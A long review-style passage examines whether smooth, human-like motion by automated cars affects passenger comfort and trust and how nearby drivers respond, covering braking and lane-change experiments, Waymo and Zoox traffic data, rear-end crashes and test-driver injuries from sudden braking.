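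One argument for making automated cars imitate human drivers is that people have learned to anticipate other human drivers, so a car that behaves differently may surprise them even if its motion is mathematically ideal. Carteni (2022), in *Do autonomous vehicles drive like humans?*, argues that developers could design and test driving software for "humanity", provided that safety is guaranteed, and that such cars could be allowed on the road as long as people cannot distinguish them from human-driven ones in everyday conditions. Carello and colleagues built their human-like trajectories but leave open whether anyone would prefer them. The difference may be small for passengers, since Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade publication, reports a trial in which 43 volunteers trusted efficient and human-like driving almost equally.

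Driving smoothly and driving like a human conflict less than they seem to, because human driving includes both small corrections and larger choices. Other drivers can rarely see small variations in speed, so copying them would gain little and make the ride worse. They can see where a car positions itself, when it starts to slow and how much room it leaves, and human drivers often make these choices in response to something on the road. A planner could brake early for a roundabout with a poor view, as the Woerden drivers did, without copying their uneven use of the pedals.

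## Comfort and trust of people inside the car

Passengers can feel small changes in speed that nearby drivers rarely see, so any effect of smoothness on comfort should be easiest to find among passengers. Experiments show clearly that passengers dislike strong acceleration, particularly sideways. The evidence on jerk is mixed, and very little of it concerns the shape of a movement.

### Acceleration, jerk and discomfort

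De Winkel, Irmak and colleagues (2023) compared the effects of acceleration and jerk in *Standards for passenger comfort in automated vehicles*. They seated 23 people in the front half of a car mounted on a moving platform. The participants kept their eyes closed while the platform moved briefly forwards, backwards, left or right and stopped again. Each person felt 136 of these pulses in random order and rated the discomfort of each relative to an average pulse, which counted as 100. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 1 ("excellent") to 7 ("terrible"), using a key each participant had filled in.

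Peak acceleration ranged from 0.4 to 2 m/s². The researchers had planned peak jerks from 0.5 to 15 m/s³, but the platform had too little room for the pulses at 0.5, so the lowest peak jerk anyone felt was 1 m/s³. For forward pulses in which acceleration followed a sine wave, the fitted relation was:

discomfort = constant + 2.297 × peak acceleration − 0.052 × peak jerk

The multiplier for acceleration rises to 2.544 for backward pulses and 2.987 for sideways ones. Acceleration affected discomfort far more than jerk did. Raising the peak acceleration from 0.4 to 2 m/s² adds 3.7 points of discomfort in a forward pulse and 4.8 in a sideways one, whereas raising the peak jerk from 1 to 15 m/s³ reduces it by 0.7. The effect of acceleration was also much more consistent across people. Higher acceleration increased discomfort for 22 of the 23 people, while higher jerk increased it for 6, reduced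 it for 12 and had no clear effect on 5.

It seems odd that jerk should make a ride more comfortable, and the likely reason is that the pulses with higher jerk were shorter. For a sine wave:

duration = 2π × peak acceleration ÷ peak jerk

A pulse that peaks at 1.1 m/s² lasts 0.86 seconds at a peak jerk of 8 m/s³ but only 0.46 seconds at 15 m/s³. Some participants said the pulses with higher jerk were too brief to bother them, while others found the stronger kick more uncomfortable. De Winkel and colleagues accept that higher jerk might still increase discomfort if the duration stayed the same.

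The experiment also included a small test of pulse shape, in which acceleration rose and fell in straight lines instead of following a sine wave. By the formula given earlier, these triangular pulses have a dimensionless jerk of 256, compared with 195 for the sine waves, so they are slightly less smooth. Yet people found them more comfortable, by about 0.6 points at a peak acceleration of 1.1 m/s². Duration may again explain the difference, because a triangular pulse with the same peak acceleration and jerk is 36% shorter. None of the pulses contained a pause or a correction, so the experiment did not test how passengers react to hesitant motion.

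De Winkel and colleagues also estimated the highest peak acceleration that fits each verbal rating, assuming a sine wave with a peak jerk of 8 m/s³:

| Rating | Forwards | Sideways |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 0.28 m/s² | 0.03 m/s² |
| Very good | 0.56 m/s² | 0.31 m/s² |
| Good | 0.89 m/s² | 0.64 m/s² |
| So-so | 1.23 m/s² | 0.98 m/s² |
| Bad | 1.89 m/s² | 1.64 m/s² |
| Very bad | 2.12 m/s² | 1.87 m/s² |

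Anything stronger counts as terrible. The values below 0.4 m/s² and above 2 m/s² are extrapolations, because they lie outside the range that participants felt.

The sideways acceleration in a smooth lane change resembles a sine wave, because the car accelerates one way and then the other. By these limits, the smooth six-second lane change calculated earlier would be good (0.56 m/s²), the smooth four-second one bad (1.26 m/s²) and the two-second one terrible (5.05 m/s²). The hesitant six-second lane change (1.62 m/s²) would be rated bad, the same as the smooth four-second one, because the limits depend on peak acceleration and not its shape. The comparison is rough, since no pulse lasted longer than 2.5 seconds, but it suggests that nuPlan's sideways limit of 4.89 m/s² is much too high to indicate comfort.

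Participants also said that not knowing what was coming was uncomfortable in itself. A passenger who can see a bend ahead might therefore tolerate acceleration above these limits.

### Braking in one step or two

*User evaluation of comfortable deceleration profiles for highly automated driving* (Horn, Rossner and colleagues, 2024) describes a braking test on a track in Germany. Each of the 36 participants sat in the driver's seat of a self-driving Volkswagen Golf as it slowed for two bends, a speed-limit sign and a stop sign.

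The car braked in three ways. One was a single steady build-up of braking, as in current driver assistance systems. The other two imitated a professional chauffeur, who eased off the accelerator, let the car coast for about two seconds and then braked.

| | One step | Two steps, gentler | Two steps, harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak deceleration | 1.0 m/s² | 1.0 m/s² | 1.5 m/s² |
| Jerk in the first step | 0.6 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s³ | 1.0 m/s³ |
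| Jerk in the second step | none | 0.3 m/s³ | 0.6 m/s³ |
| Time to reach the peak | 1.7 s | 4.2 s | 4.2 s |

Average comfort was above 6 out of 7 for all three. The differences between them narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.053, partial η² = 0.085), and ratings so close to the top of the scale left little room for a difference to show.

When participants ranked the three braking styles, they put the gentler two-step braking first significantly more often than the harder two-step braking (p = 0.011), but not significantly more often than the single-step braking (p = 0.28). In interviews about the drives in which they had watched the road, they used words such as "jerky" and "too sporty" for the single-step and harder two-step braking, but not for the gentler one. Horn and colleagues attribute this to its lower jerk, but its jerk was lower only in the second step, and its first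 step had more jerk than the single-step braking.

The two chauffeur styles had similar shapes, so the preference for the gentler one reflects gentleness rather than smoothness. The comparison with single-step braking would be more relevant to smoothness. Passengers liked braking that builds up, levels off and builds up again at least as well as braking that builds up once, even though its shape is less smooth. However, it also started earlier, and some passengers praised its timing.

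People inside the car found stopping at the stop sign more comfortable (6.6) than slowing down elsewhere (6.3 to 6.4). Some said they preferred a quicker, more responsive stop there so that they could drive on sooner.

Each participant also rode with every type of braking while playing a game on a phone. Playing the game did not significantly change the comfort ratings (p = 0.051), but 11 people said they could not tell at least two of the types apart. Passengers who are reading or working may therefore be less sensitive to differences in braking, at least when the braking is this mild.

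Horn and colleagues cite earlier studies in which jerk affected comfort more than acceleration did, and in which passengers disliked a rapid build-up of braking that lasted two seconds. Those findings do not necessarily contradict the results from Delft, where most high-jerk pulses lasted less than a second.

### Three driving styles on the same road

Whole drives are closer to what passengers experience, although they make it harder to identify the cause of a rating. Peng, Merat and colleagues (2022), in *Drivers’ Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles*, had 24 people ride along a simulated English road in the moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The drive lasted about 15 minutes. Participants rated 24 sections of the road from −5 to +5, for comfort on one day and for naturalness (closeness to their own driving) on another.

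Two of the three driving styles were recorded from human drivers, one defensive and one aggressive. The third came from a machine-learning program trained on data from ten drivers. It kept near the middle of the lane and often changed speed because it looked only one second ahead.

| Comparison | Odds ratio for comfort | Odds ratio for naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive against machine-learning | 7.21 | 4.98 |
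| Defensive against aggressive | 4.01 | 1.92 |
| Aggressive against machine-learning | 1.80 | 2.59 |

An odds ratio of 7.21 means the odds of a higher comfort rating were about seven times as high for the defensive style. All six differences were statistically significant. But when participants gave a single rating after the whole drive, the aggressive style was not rated significantly more comfortable than the machine-learning one.

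The defensive style changed speed less often and more gently than the machine-learning one, which fits the claim that smoothness matters. But Peng and colleagues judged this difference from speed graphs and did not test it. The styles also differed in other ways, and the aggressive one was faster than the other two.

People did not always find natural driving comfortable. The 11 participants who scored higher on a thrill-seeking questionnaire found the aggressive style about as natural as the defensive one, but less comfortable. Passengers can evidently recognise a style as their own and still prefer another when someone else, or a computer, is driving.

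### Sideways and turning motion

Peng, Wei and colleagues later analysed the same ratings in *User comfort and naturalness of automated driving* to find which features of the car's motion predicted them. They took the peak value of each measure in each section, leaving out a roundabout. The table shows how the comfort rating changed when a measure rose by one standard deviation and the others stayed the same. Yaw is the car's rotation about its vertical axis.

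| Peak value in the section | Change in comfort rating |
|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration | −0.93 |
| Yaw acceleration | −0.57 |
| Yaw rate | +0.37 |
| Forward jerk | +0.34 |
| Yaw | +0.19 |
| Speed | +0.08 (not significant) |
| Forward acceleration | −0.08 (not significant) |
| Position across the road | −0.07 (not significant) |

Sideways and turning motion mattered more than forward motion, partly because the road had many bends and no other traffic. The car never had to brake suddenly, so its forward acceleration may always have been acceptable.

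As in Delft, higher forward jerk was associated with more comfort. Peng and colleagues suggest that the jerk was too brief to be unpleasant, but they did not measure how long it lasted.

The researchers left sideways jerk out of the analysis because it correlated so strongly with yaw acceleration (r = 0.92). This was nearly inevitable, since they had calculated sideways jerk from the car's speed, yaw rate and yaw acceleration. The effect of yaw acceleration could therefore equally be an effect of sideways jerk, which would mean that passengers do dislike sideways jerk.

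These results are less certain than they look because the 24 people rated only 69 combinations of driving style and road section, and the model did not account for them all rating the same ones. Together, the measures of motion explained 11% of the variation in comfort. Including differences between people and between driving styles raised this to 47%.

### Similarity to the passenger's own driving

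The participants had also driven the road themselves, so Peng and colleagues could calculate how far each automated drive differed from each person's own:

difference = √[(A₁ − B₁)² + (A₂ − B₂)² + …]

Here A is a measure, such as speed, from the automated drive, and B is the same measure at the same place in the person's own drive. A negative coefficient in the table below means people gave lower ratings when the car drove less like them.

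| Difference in | Comfort | Naturalness |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | −0.46 | −0.75 |
| Yaw | −0.46 | −0.37 |
| Forward jerk | −0.36 | −0.46 |
| Sideways jerk | +0.56 | +0.40 |

People were more comfortable when the car's driving was similar to their own on the first three measures, but they were also more comfortable when its sideways jerk differed from their own. In *Understanding and Improving User Comfort in Automated Driving*, a doctoral thesis on this research, Peng (2024) concludes that imitating human patterns of sideways jerk might worsen passengers' ratings.

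One explanation is that people don't notice their own uneven steering, because they know what their hands are about to do, but would notice the same unevenness as passengers. A car that differed from them by steering more smoothly would then be more comfortable. However, the formula does not show whether the car was smoother or rougher than the person. If a driver's sideways jerk swings between +1 and −1 m/s³, the formula gives the same difference for a car with no sideways jerk as for one whose jerk swings between +2 and −2 m/s³ at the same moments. Comparing the size of the jerk in the two drives would show which was smoother.

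It is also strange that a car seemed more natural when its sideways jerk differed from the participant's own, since "natural" meant closest to the participant's own driving. People may not know how they steer, or may call a ride natural because they like it. The result could also be a by-product of the model, because the differences in sideways jerk overlapped heavily with those in yaw acceleration and yaw rate. All the measures of similarity together explained only 4% of the variation in comfort.

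### Trust, speed and the direction of the seat

These experiments measured comfort but not trust. *Passenger Comfort and Trust on First-time Use of a Shared Autonomous Shuttle* (Paddeu, Parkhurst and Shergold) measured both on a disused airfield in England. Fifty-five people rode in pairs in a four-seat driverless shuttle, accompanied by a safety steward and a researcher. Each person took four rides around the same circuit, facing forwards or backwards, at a top speed of 8 or 16 km/h. After each ride they rated their trust from 0 to 10.

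| | Facing forwards | Facing backwards |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 8 km/h | 8.74 | 8.60 |
| Up to 16 km/h | 8.34 | 6.72 |

Speed (F = 18.6) and seat direction (F = 15.4) significantly affected trust (p < 0.001 for each). They also interacted, in that seat direction hardly mattered at the lower speed, but at the higher speed people facing backwards trusted the shuttle 1.6 points less than those facing forwards.

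Smoothness cannot explain the effect of seat direction, because passengers facing forwards and backwards in the same shuttle followed the same trajectory. Paddeu and colleagues had predicted this effect because passengers facing backwards cannot see where the vehicle is going. Changes in acceleration and jerk may help explain the effect of speed, because driving the same circuit faster raises both. But passengers also know that a faster shuttle does more harm if it fails.

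Comfort barely changed, with averages from 6.35 to 6.60 and no significant differences. The comfort score averaged six ratings, for seating, noise, acceleration and braking, vibration, temperature and personal space. Several of these had little to do with how the shuttle moved, so the average may have hidden a change in the ratings that did.

### Driving style and the growth of trust

Passengers may trust an automated car more if it drives as they would, or more cautiously. Vasile, Seitz and colleagues (2023), in *Influences of Personal Driving Styles and Experienced System Characteristics*, tested this on a motorway near Stuttgart with 42 Mercedes-Benz employees, none of whom worked on driver assistance. The researchers recorded each person's driving, then drove them along the same route in an automated car with a defensive style. They expected trust to grow most among people whose own driving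 was less defensive than the car's.

Trust rose significantly after the ride. The difference between the person's driving style and the car's had no effect on this increase, but it did affect comfort. Very defensive to moderate drivers, whose style was similar to the car's, found the ride more comfortable than moderate to very aggressive drivers did. Both groups felt equally safe.

Riding without incident may be enough to raise trust, whatever the driving style. The study cannot show whether passengers would have trusted a rougher car less, because everyone rode in the same defensively driven car. According to Vasile and colleagues, two earlier simulator studies suggested that passengers trust a car more when its driving style is like their own, while two other studies found that driving style had no influence on trust.

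### Jerk and feeling safe

George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) compared the car's jerk with people's ratings in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, although the participants partly steered the car themselves. Twenty-four people at Delft overtook slower traffic on a simulated two-lane road while the car held 50 km/h. In some trials the driver and the software steered together, and in others the software gave up control whenever the driver turned the wheel firmly enough. In every automated trial, the software steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the crash.

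People felt less safe in trials with more jerk (slope −0.22, p = 0.01). The link was stronger when control passed back and forth (slope −0.31, p = 0.01). George and colleagues report no such link between jerk and trust.

They had not predicted the link with safety, and they present it as something to test in future. In their models, they compared seven ratings with nine measures of behaviour, without correcting for the number of comparisons. About three of the 63 comparisons would fall below p = 0.05 by chance alone. They had predicted only one link with jerk, that more of it would reduce the sense of control, and this link was not significant (p = 0.08).

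Feeling unsafe could also cause jerk rather than result from it, since a driver who sees the car heading for a motorcyclist might wrench the wheel. People also felt safer in trials where they spent longer in the opposite lane while overtaking, so duration may matter too.

The simulator did not move, so participants saw the effects of jerk without feeling them. This makes the result more relevant to nearby drivers than most research on passengers. But participants also saw the whole scene swing and felt the steering wheel push against their hands, which a driver behind the car would not.

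### Does comfort lead to trust?

Paddeu and colleagues found a strong correlation between comfort and trust and interpreted trust as an important predictor of comfort. Comfort could equally lead to trust, or both could depend on something else, such as enthusiasm for technology or a habit of giving high ratings.

One of their results makes that last explanation plausible. Before anyone had ridden in the shuttle, the comfort people expected already correlated with their initial trust (r = 0.609, p < 0.001). The two shared about 37% of their variation (0.609²). A similar correlation after a ride would therefore not show that the ride had caused it.

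The rides also show that trust can change while the comfort score stays the same. In Stuttgart, similarity of driving style affected comfort but not the growth of trust. Making a car more comfortable therefore may not make people trust it more.

*TRUCE-AV* (Bhalla, Hellert and colleagues, 2025) offers data that could help separate comfort from trust. In the study, 31 people took two simulated automated drives of 11 to 12 minutes each. They squeezed a hand-held lever to show their discomfort from moment to moment, and rated their trust from 1 to 10 at 17 points. Sensors recorded their heart rate, gaze direction and facial expressions.

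Bhalla and colleagues trained machine-learning models to estimate trust and comfort from these bodily signals, without using the car's motion. They also logged the car's speed and acceleration 120 times a second, so other researchers could calculate smoothness scores and compare them with the ratings. Those researchers would have to allow for events in the drives, such as a pedestrian crossing the road, an ambulance overtaking and a sad podcast. A car that brakes for a pedestrian has more jerk than one on an empty road, but its passenger may feel uneasy because of the pedestrian rather than the jerk. This simulator did not move either.

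These experiments do not show that smoothness causes comfort or trust. That would require giving passengers smooth and uneven versions of the same manoeuvre, with the same duration and peak acceleration, and asking about both comfort and trust, which none of the experiments did.

### From passengers to nearby drivers

Acceleration limits and preferences for types of braking depend on people inside the car feeling the motion. An experiment that Horn and colleagues cite found that people can feel a difference in jerk of about 0.5 m/s³. A driver in the car behind sees much less of the motion than the people inside feel.

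Suppose a driver is following 30 metres behind the test car at a constant speed, with no help from brake lights. By the threshold used earlier for noticing that the gap is closing, that driver would notice the single-step braking after 2.2 seconds, the gentler two-step braking after 2.9 and the harder two-step braking after 2.8. Passengers clearly preferred the gentler two-step version, but the driver behind would see almost no difference between the two until then. If the car first slows by easing off the accelerator, as the chauffeur did, its brake lights may stay off for the first 2.5 seconds. The driver behind could therefore take longer to notice the early, gradual braking that passengers praised than the single-step braking.

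Passengers and the drivers behind them both seem to dislike strong sideways motion, since the drivers who watched a merge from behind in the Karlsruhe videos also preferred slow lane changes. But passengers respond to a push they feel, whereas the driver behind may just want more time to react. If so, a measure that predicts comfort for one group may not predict it for the other.

The findings about anticipation should apply more directly to nearby drivers, because they do not depend on feeling the car's motion. Passengers disliked pulses they could not predict, and trusted a faster shuttle less when they could not see where it was going. Nearby drivers can see the road but not the automated car's plan, so they too may be less at ease when they cannot tell what it will do next.

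Peng and colleagues suggest that brief forward jerk, which passengers tolerate, could serve as a signal to people outside the car. They point to an experiment in which human drivers were more willing to go ahead of an automated car after it had briefly slowed down. This "nudge" makes the car's motion less smooth but not noticeably less comfortable for passengers.

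## Automated cars in public traffic

Researchers can rarely ask drivers on public roads how they feel about an automated car nearby, so they record how people drive around it. Most of this research concerns the distance drivers keep behind an automated car, which is only an indirect sign of trust.

### Following an automated car

Researchers usually express following distance as headway, the time between two cars passing the same point. Wen, Cui and Jian (2022) calculated headways from public recordings by Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. Reddy, Hoogendoorn and Farah (2026) summarise the results in *Calibration of car-following models of human driven vehicles interacting with automated vehicles*. Drivers kept a headway of 2.23 seconds behind Waymo's cars and 2.38 seconds behind human-driven ones, a difference of about 2 metres at 50 km/h. Their speed varied more behind Waymo's cars than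 behind human-driven ones at low speeds, and less at high speeds.

A Waymo car has visible sensors on its roof, so drivers may be responding to its appearance. Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *Field experiments on longitudinal characteristics of human driver behavior*, tested this with ten drivers, who each made 14 runs at up to 60 km/h. When the drivers could tell which car was automated, only some changed how they followed it. Those who believed in the technology kept shorter headways, and sceptics kept longer ones. When the drivers could not tell, Zhao and colleagues found no significant difference. They conclude that people respond to their own trust in the technology rather than to how the car drives. With only ten drivers, the study could have missed a small effect of how the car drives.

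In *Integration of automated vehicles in mixed traffic*, Mahdinia, Mohammadnazar and colleagues (2021) analysed an experiment in which nine drivers followed the same automated car as it reproduced either a human driver's changes of speed or those of automated driving. When the car reproduced automated driving, the followers' speed varied about 19% less and their acceleration about 24% less, according to Reddy and colleagues. The drivers also matched the car's speed more closely.

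The results of the two experiments are compatible if drivers choose their following distance partly based on what they believe about the car ahead, but have to adjust their speed to how it moves.

### Copying a steadier car

A follower's speed can become steadier without any change in comfort or trust. Suppose a driver behaves according to this simple rule:

follower's acceleration = 0.5 × (speed of the car ahead − follower's speed)

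If the car ahead varies its speed by 1 metre per second either way every ten seconds, the follower's speed varies by 0.62 metres per second either way. If the car ahead halves its variation and the follower's driver keeps to the same rule, the follower's variation also halves, to 0.31 metres per second.

Lu (鲁, 2023) found this effect in recordings of real traffic, where automated cars steadied the drivers behind them mainly by varying their own speed less. *Beyond behavioural change* uses recordings from Lyft's automated cars to examine why drivers keep shorter headways behind automated cars than behind human-driven ones. It attributes the difference partly to the automated cars' steadier and more uniform driving, and partly to the conditions of data collection, because the two groups of drivers were in different following situations. A simple comparison of average headways would therefore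 overstate how much people change their behaviour near automated cars.

Drivers may also copy the distances other cars keep. Reddy and colleagues describe two simulator experiments in which participants could not recognise the automated cars. In one, the automated cars kept short headways, and participants' median headway was 1.35 seconds when all the other cars were automated and 2.09 seconds when none were. In the other, the automated cars left longer gaps, and participants' average headway rose from 3 to 3.5 seconds on the main motorway but fell from 2.3 to 1.3 seconds near slip roads, perhaps because traffic there was denser.

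Reddy and colleagues tried to separate the effects of a car's appearance from those of its driving style in a simulator. Each of 47 participants drove a route several times among cars that looked either automated or ordinary. The cars drove either in a human style or in an automated one, with constant headways and strict observance of the speed limit. At the end of the route, participants followed another car through a traffic jam. Reddy and colleagues report shorter headways behind cars that looked automated, but they found no robust differences when they compared typical values. The clearest result was that participants' headways differed less from one another when the cars both looked automated and drove in the automated style.

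This experiment provides little evidence about smoothness. The driving styles differed earlier in the route, but Reddy and colleagues took their measurements in the traffic jam, where the car ahead followed preset speed changes and differed between conditions only in appearance.

### Pulling in ahead of a Waymo car

Drivers may show trust more clearly when they pull in ahead of an automated car, because they then rely on it to slow down if necessary. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou, 2026) used Waymo's recordings to compare 706 such lane changes ahead of Waymo cars with 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. As drivers entered the new lane, the median gap behind them was 7.58 metres to a Waymo car and 9.57 metres to a human-driven one. In cases with similar speeds, the gaps were 7.51 and 9.25 metres.

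Alhuraish and colleagues offer two explanations. Drivers may exploit a car they expect to give way, or its smooth and reliable braking may make a short gap seem less risky. Only the second involves smoothness, and the researchers did not test whether drivers accepted shorter gaps when the Waymo car had moved more smoothly.

The drivers' speed may explain part of the difference. Those pulling in ahead of a Waymo car were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than it, compared with 3.8 km/h for those pulling in ahead of a human-driven car, and a driver who is pulling away needs less room. Gaps under 5 metres were also rarer ahead of Waymo's cars (9.1% against 14.4%), which does not suggest that drivers were recklessly exploiting them.

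The measurements also need checking. Alhuraish and colleagues report a median of 12.10 metres for the smallest distance to the Waymo car during the whole lane change, but a median of 7.58 metres for the distance at entry. Entry is part of the lane change, so the first median cannot be larger than the second. The figures for human-driven cars have the same problem.

### When a Waymo car changes lanes

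*Analysis of discretionary lane-changing behaviors of autonomous vehicles based on real-world data* (Wen, Huang and colleagues, 2023) studied the driver following a car that changes lanes by choice. It compared 180 lane changes by Waymo's cars with 178 by human drivers, all on surface roads rather than motorways. The table gives the averages, where variation is the standard deviation during the lane change.

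| | Waymo car | Human driver | Significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | 6.43 s | 6.63 s | No |
| Time gap to the driver behind | 1.58 s | 1.56 s | No |
| Time gap to the car ahead in the new lane | 1.70 s | 1.51 s | Yes |
| Variation in the following car's speed | 0.85 m/s | 1.05 m/s | Yes |
| Variation in its acceleration | 0.376 m/s² | 0.389 m/s² | No |
| Variation in its yaw rate | 1.00°/s | 1.16°/s | Yes |

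The lane changes being compared took about the same time and left the driver behind about the same room, so neither duration nor that gap easily explains why following drivers kept a steadier speed behind Waymo's cars. Smoother motion might explain it, but Wen and colleagues did not compare how smoothly the cars changed lanes. The larger gap ahead of Waymo's cars could also be a reason, since a car with more room in front is less likely to brake after changing lanes. The evidence for a difference in speed variation is also fairly weak (p = 0.046).

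Wen and colleagues also estimate the crash risk per lane change at 1.0% for Waymo cars (95% confidence interval 0.1–3.9%) and 2.0% for human drivers (0.3–7.8%). The intervals overlap so much that the true risks could be equal. Both estimates are implausibly high, because at 2% a human driver would crash about once every 50 lane changes. The method extrapolates from short gaps to collisions, and evidently does so badly here.

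### A gentle lane change that forced hard braking

The clearest conflict between a car's own motion and its effect on others appeared in tests of cars with assisted lane changes near Nashville. In *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025) had some of these cars pull in ahead of another test car on a motorway open to ordinary traffic. Once, the system in one car (car A) pulled in so close that the driver behind had to brake harder than 3 m/s². The people in the test cars felt that the situation was unsafe, and the researchers did not try to repeat it.

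Car A was not the most assertive car. Car D changed lanes fastest, and the people who rode in it never complained that this was uncomfortable or unsafe. Mattas and colleagues fitted a curve to each car's sideways speed, in which the speed rises and falls along two halves of a cosine wave. For such a curve:

peak sideways acceleration = π × peak sideways speed ÷ (2 × time to reach that speed)

This formula, and a similar one for jerk, give the following values for a typical lane change by each car:

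| | Car A | Car D |
|---|---|---|
| Duration | 8.4 s | 5.6 s |
| Peak sideways speed | 0.88 m/s | 1.34 m/s |
| Peak sideways acceleration | 0.38 m/s² | 0.80 m/s² |
| Peak sideways jerk | 0.33 m/s³ | 0.96 m/s³ |

Car A was therefore less than half as forceful as car D. Each system's lane changes varied little, so the lane change that forced the hard braking was probably about as gentle as that system's others. The driver behind had to brake because the gap was too small, and smoother sideways motion would not have made the gap larger.

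Mattas and colleagues did not test car D with a car close behind, so it may also force following drivers to brake hard. One event does not show how often car A does this, although they expect it to happen elsewhere because the system behaves so consistently. Drivers behind all three cars tested this way often braked more mildly, at between 0.5 and 3 m/s².

### Who the lane-change rules protect

Mattas and colleagues compared the gaps with a safe distance from UN Regulation 171, which covers systems that steer and control speed while a driver supervises. The regulation does not apply in the United States. It takes over the idea from UN Regulation 79, under which most cars with assisted lane changes in Europe gained approval. At the start of the lane change, the distance to the car behind in the new lane must be at least:

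critical distance = (v₂ − v₁) × 1.4 s + (v₂ − v₁)² ÷ (2 × 3 m/s²) + v₁ × 1 s

Here v₁ is the speed of the car changing lanes and v₂ is the speed of the car behind. At the critical distance, the driver behind can take 1.4 seconds to react, then brake at 3 m/s², and still keep a one-second gap. If the car changing lanes is travelling at 25 m/s and the one behind at 30 m/s, the critical distance is 7 + 4.2 + 25, or about 36 metres. If both are travelling at 25 m/s, it is 25 metres. Near Nashville, both the assisted systems and the human drivers started some lane changes at less than the critical distance.

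This rule protects the driver behind by requiring enough room for the lane change, but it does not require the lane change to be smooth. The formula contains only speeds and distances, so a hesitant lane change needs no more room than a steady one. A limit on sideways acceleration or jerk mainly protects the people inside the car.

Such a limit can still help the driver behind by ruling out very quick lane changes. For example, limiting sideways acceleration to 1 m/s² would make a minimum-jerk lane change of 3.5 metres last at least 4.5 seconds. But car A would easily have met that limit, so the limit would not have prevented the hard braking.

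### Cars that stop in the road

A stationary car has no jerk, but it can be very hard for other drivers to deal with. *The Halting Problem*, by Barry Brown, Mathias Broth and Erik Vinkhuyzen, examines such situations using 18 hours of footage of self-driving cars from 70 YouTube videos. In The Conversation's *Driverless cars stopping dead seems to be a default setting*, Brown writes that these cars tend to stop in the middle of the road as soon as they meet a perceived problem, and that stopping is not always safe and can cause bigger problems.

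In *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (2024), Brown's explanation concerns communication more than comfort. He writes that road users can combine elements of driving to make and accept offers, show urgency, make requests and display preferences. When a car stops for no obvious reason, other drivers have little idea whether it is giving way, waiting or unable to continue, and they have to decide whether to pass it without knowing when it will move again. Stopping more gradually would not solve this problem.

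The videos help explain how such encounters go wrong but can't show how often they do, because people choose what to film and upload, and an awkward stop is more interesting to watch than an uneventful drive. According to the University of Copenhagen (2023), the researchers deliberately studied the footage in depth instead of surveying it broadly. The videos also predate the newest driving software.

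### Rear-end collisions

If automated cars brake in ways that surprise people, human drivers should run into the back of them more often. Reddy and colleagues cite a finding by Xu and colleagues (2019) that the most common crash between an automated and a human-driven car involved a stationary automated car and a driver approaching straight from behind. One suggested explanation was that the automated car had braked suddenly, for instance for a pedestrian, and the driver had noticed too late. But the automated car may also have stopped gently, so the type of crash does not show how it braked.

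Hard braking can turn a close following distance into a collision. Suppose two cars are travelling 15 metres apart at 15 metres per second (54 km/h). The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to respond, then brakes at 6 m/s². If the car ahead brakes at 3 m/s², the gap shrinks by less than 7 metres before the speeds match, and the cars do not touch. If the car ahead brakes at 6 m/s², the driver behind hits it while going about 32 km/h faster. The speed of the car ahead falls steadily in both cases, so the two stops have the same shape, and the collision results from the harder braking.

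Recent crash figures are encouraging overall but do not show whether braking is a problem. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body, examined 736 public-road crashes in which the automated system was driving. It estimated that 22% were serious enough for a reasonable person to have reported them to the police. Of these, 89 involved Waymo's cars, 50 involved Cruise's and 10 involved Zoox's.

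These counts can't be compared as rates because the companies drove different distances. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports that Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. An overall crash rate can also hide a problem with one type of crash; for example, a car that rarely hits anything could still lead other drivers to hit it. Leaving out minor crashes makes the comparison with human drivers fairer, but it may exclude many of the low-speed bumps that unexpected braking could cause.

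Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* examines 78 crashes of driverless Waymo cars between August 2025 and March 2026, each serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag. Waymo probably drove more than 100 million miles in that period, which would mean fewer than 0.8 such crashes per million miles across all crash types. Many of the 78 involved serious mistakes by other drivers, but that does not rule out a contribution from the Waymo. For example, a driver who follows too closely is usually at fault in a rear-end collision, even if the car ahead braked unnecessarily.

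To find out whether an automated car's braking contributes to rear-end collisions, researchers would need the car's speed during the seconds before each collision. They would also need data on its ordinary braking in similar traffic, because most hard stops cause no crash. IIHS graded the crashes mainly by impact, damage and injury, which does not show whether braking contributed.

The Washington Times (2024) reports that the US road safety regulator opened an inquiry into Zoox after its cars braked suddenly and two motorcycles hit them from behind. According to the Chinese news site Ifeng (凤凰网, 2026), Zoox recalled 258 vehicles in March 2025 to correct their braking. The regulator later closed the inquiry after confirming that a software update had solved the problem. The two collisions do not show how Zoox's cars compare with human drivers.

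### Test drivers hurt by sudden braking

Sudden braking has also hurt people inside automated cars. In August 2026 the news site TechCrunch published an investigation based on injury reports to the US workplace safety regulator. *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised* (Richman, 2026) reports that the investigation found at least 24 injuries to Waymo and Zoox test drivers in 2024 and 2025, including whiplash and sprains. Ifeng attributes 16 of these to Waymo's contractors and up to 8 to Zoox, and says that sudden braking or changes of direction, not collisions, caused them.

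*Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* (Mogg, 2026) describes cases of abrupt braking in automated cars. A test driver in Phoenix was unable to work for more than 150 days after a Waymo car braked for no known reason. Waymo's cars braked hard without a clear cause in at least two other incidents. Zoox drivers reported repeated abrupt braking, sometimes for debris that did not exist. Some of Zoox's cars also stopped suddenly when an internal fault shut down the automated system.

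Waymo replied that safety was its main priority and pointed to the tens of millions of miles it had driven with human operators. Zoox said that it took injuries to its workers seriously, that hard braking was sometimes necessary, and that the injuries were few compared with the millions of miles its test fleet had driven. These distances are too vague to calculate an injury rate, and injury reports would miss hard braking that hurt nobody.

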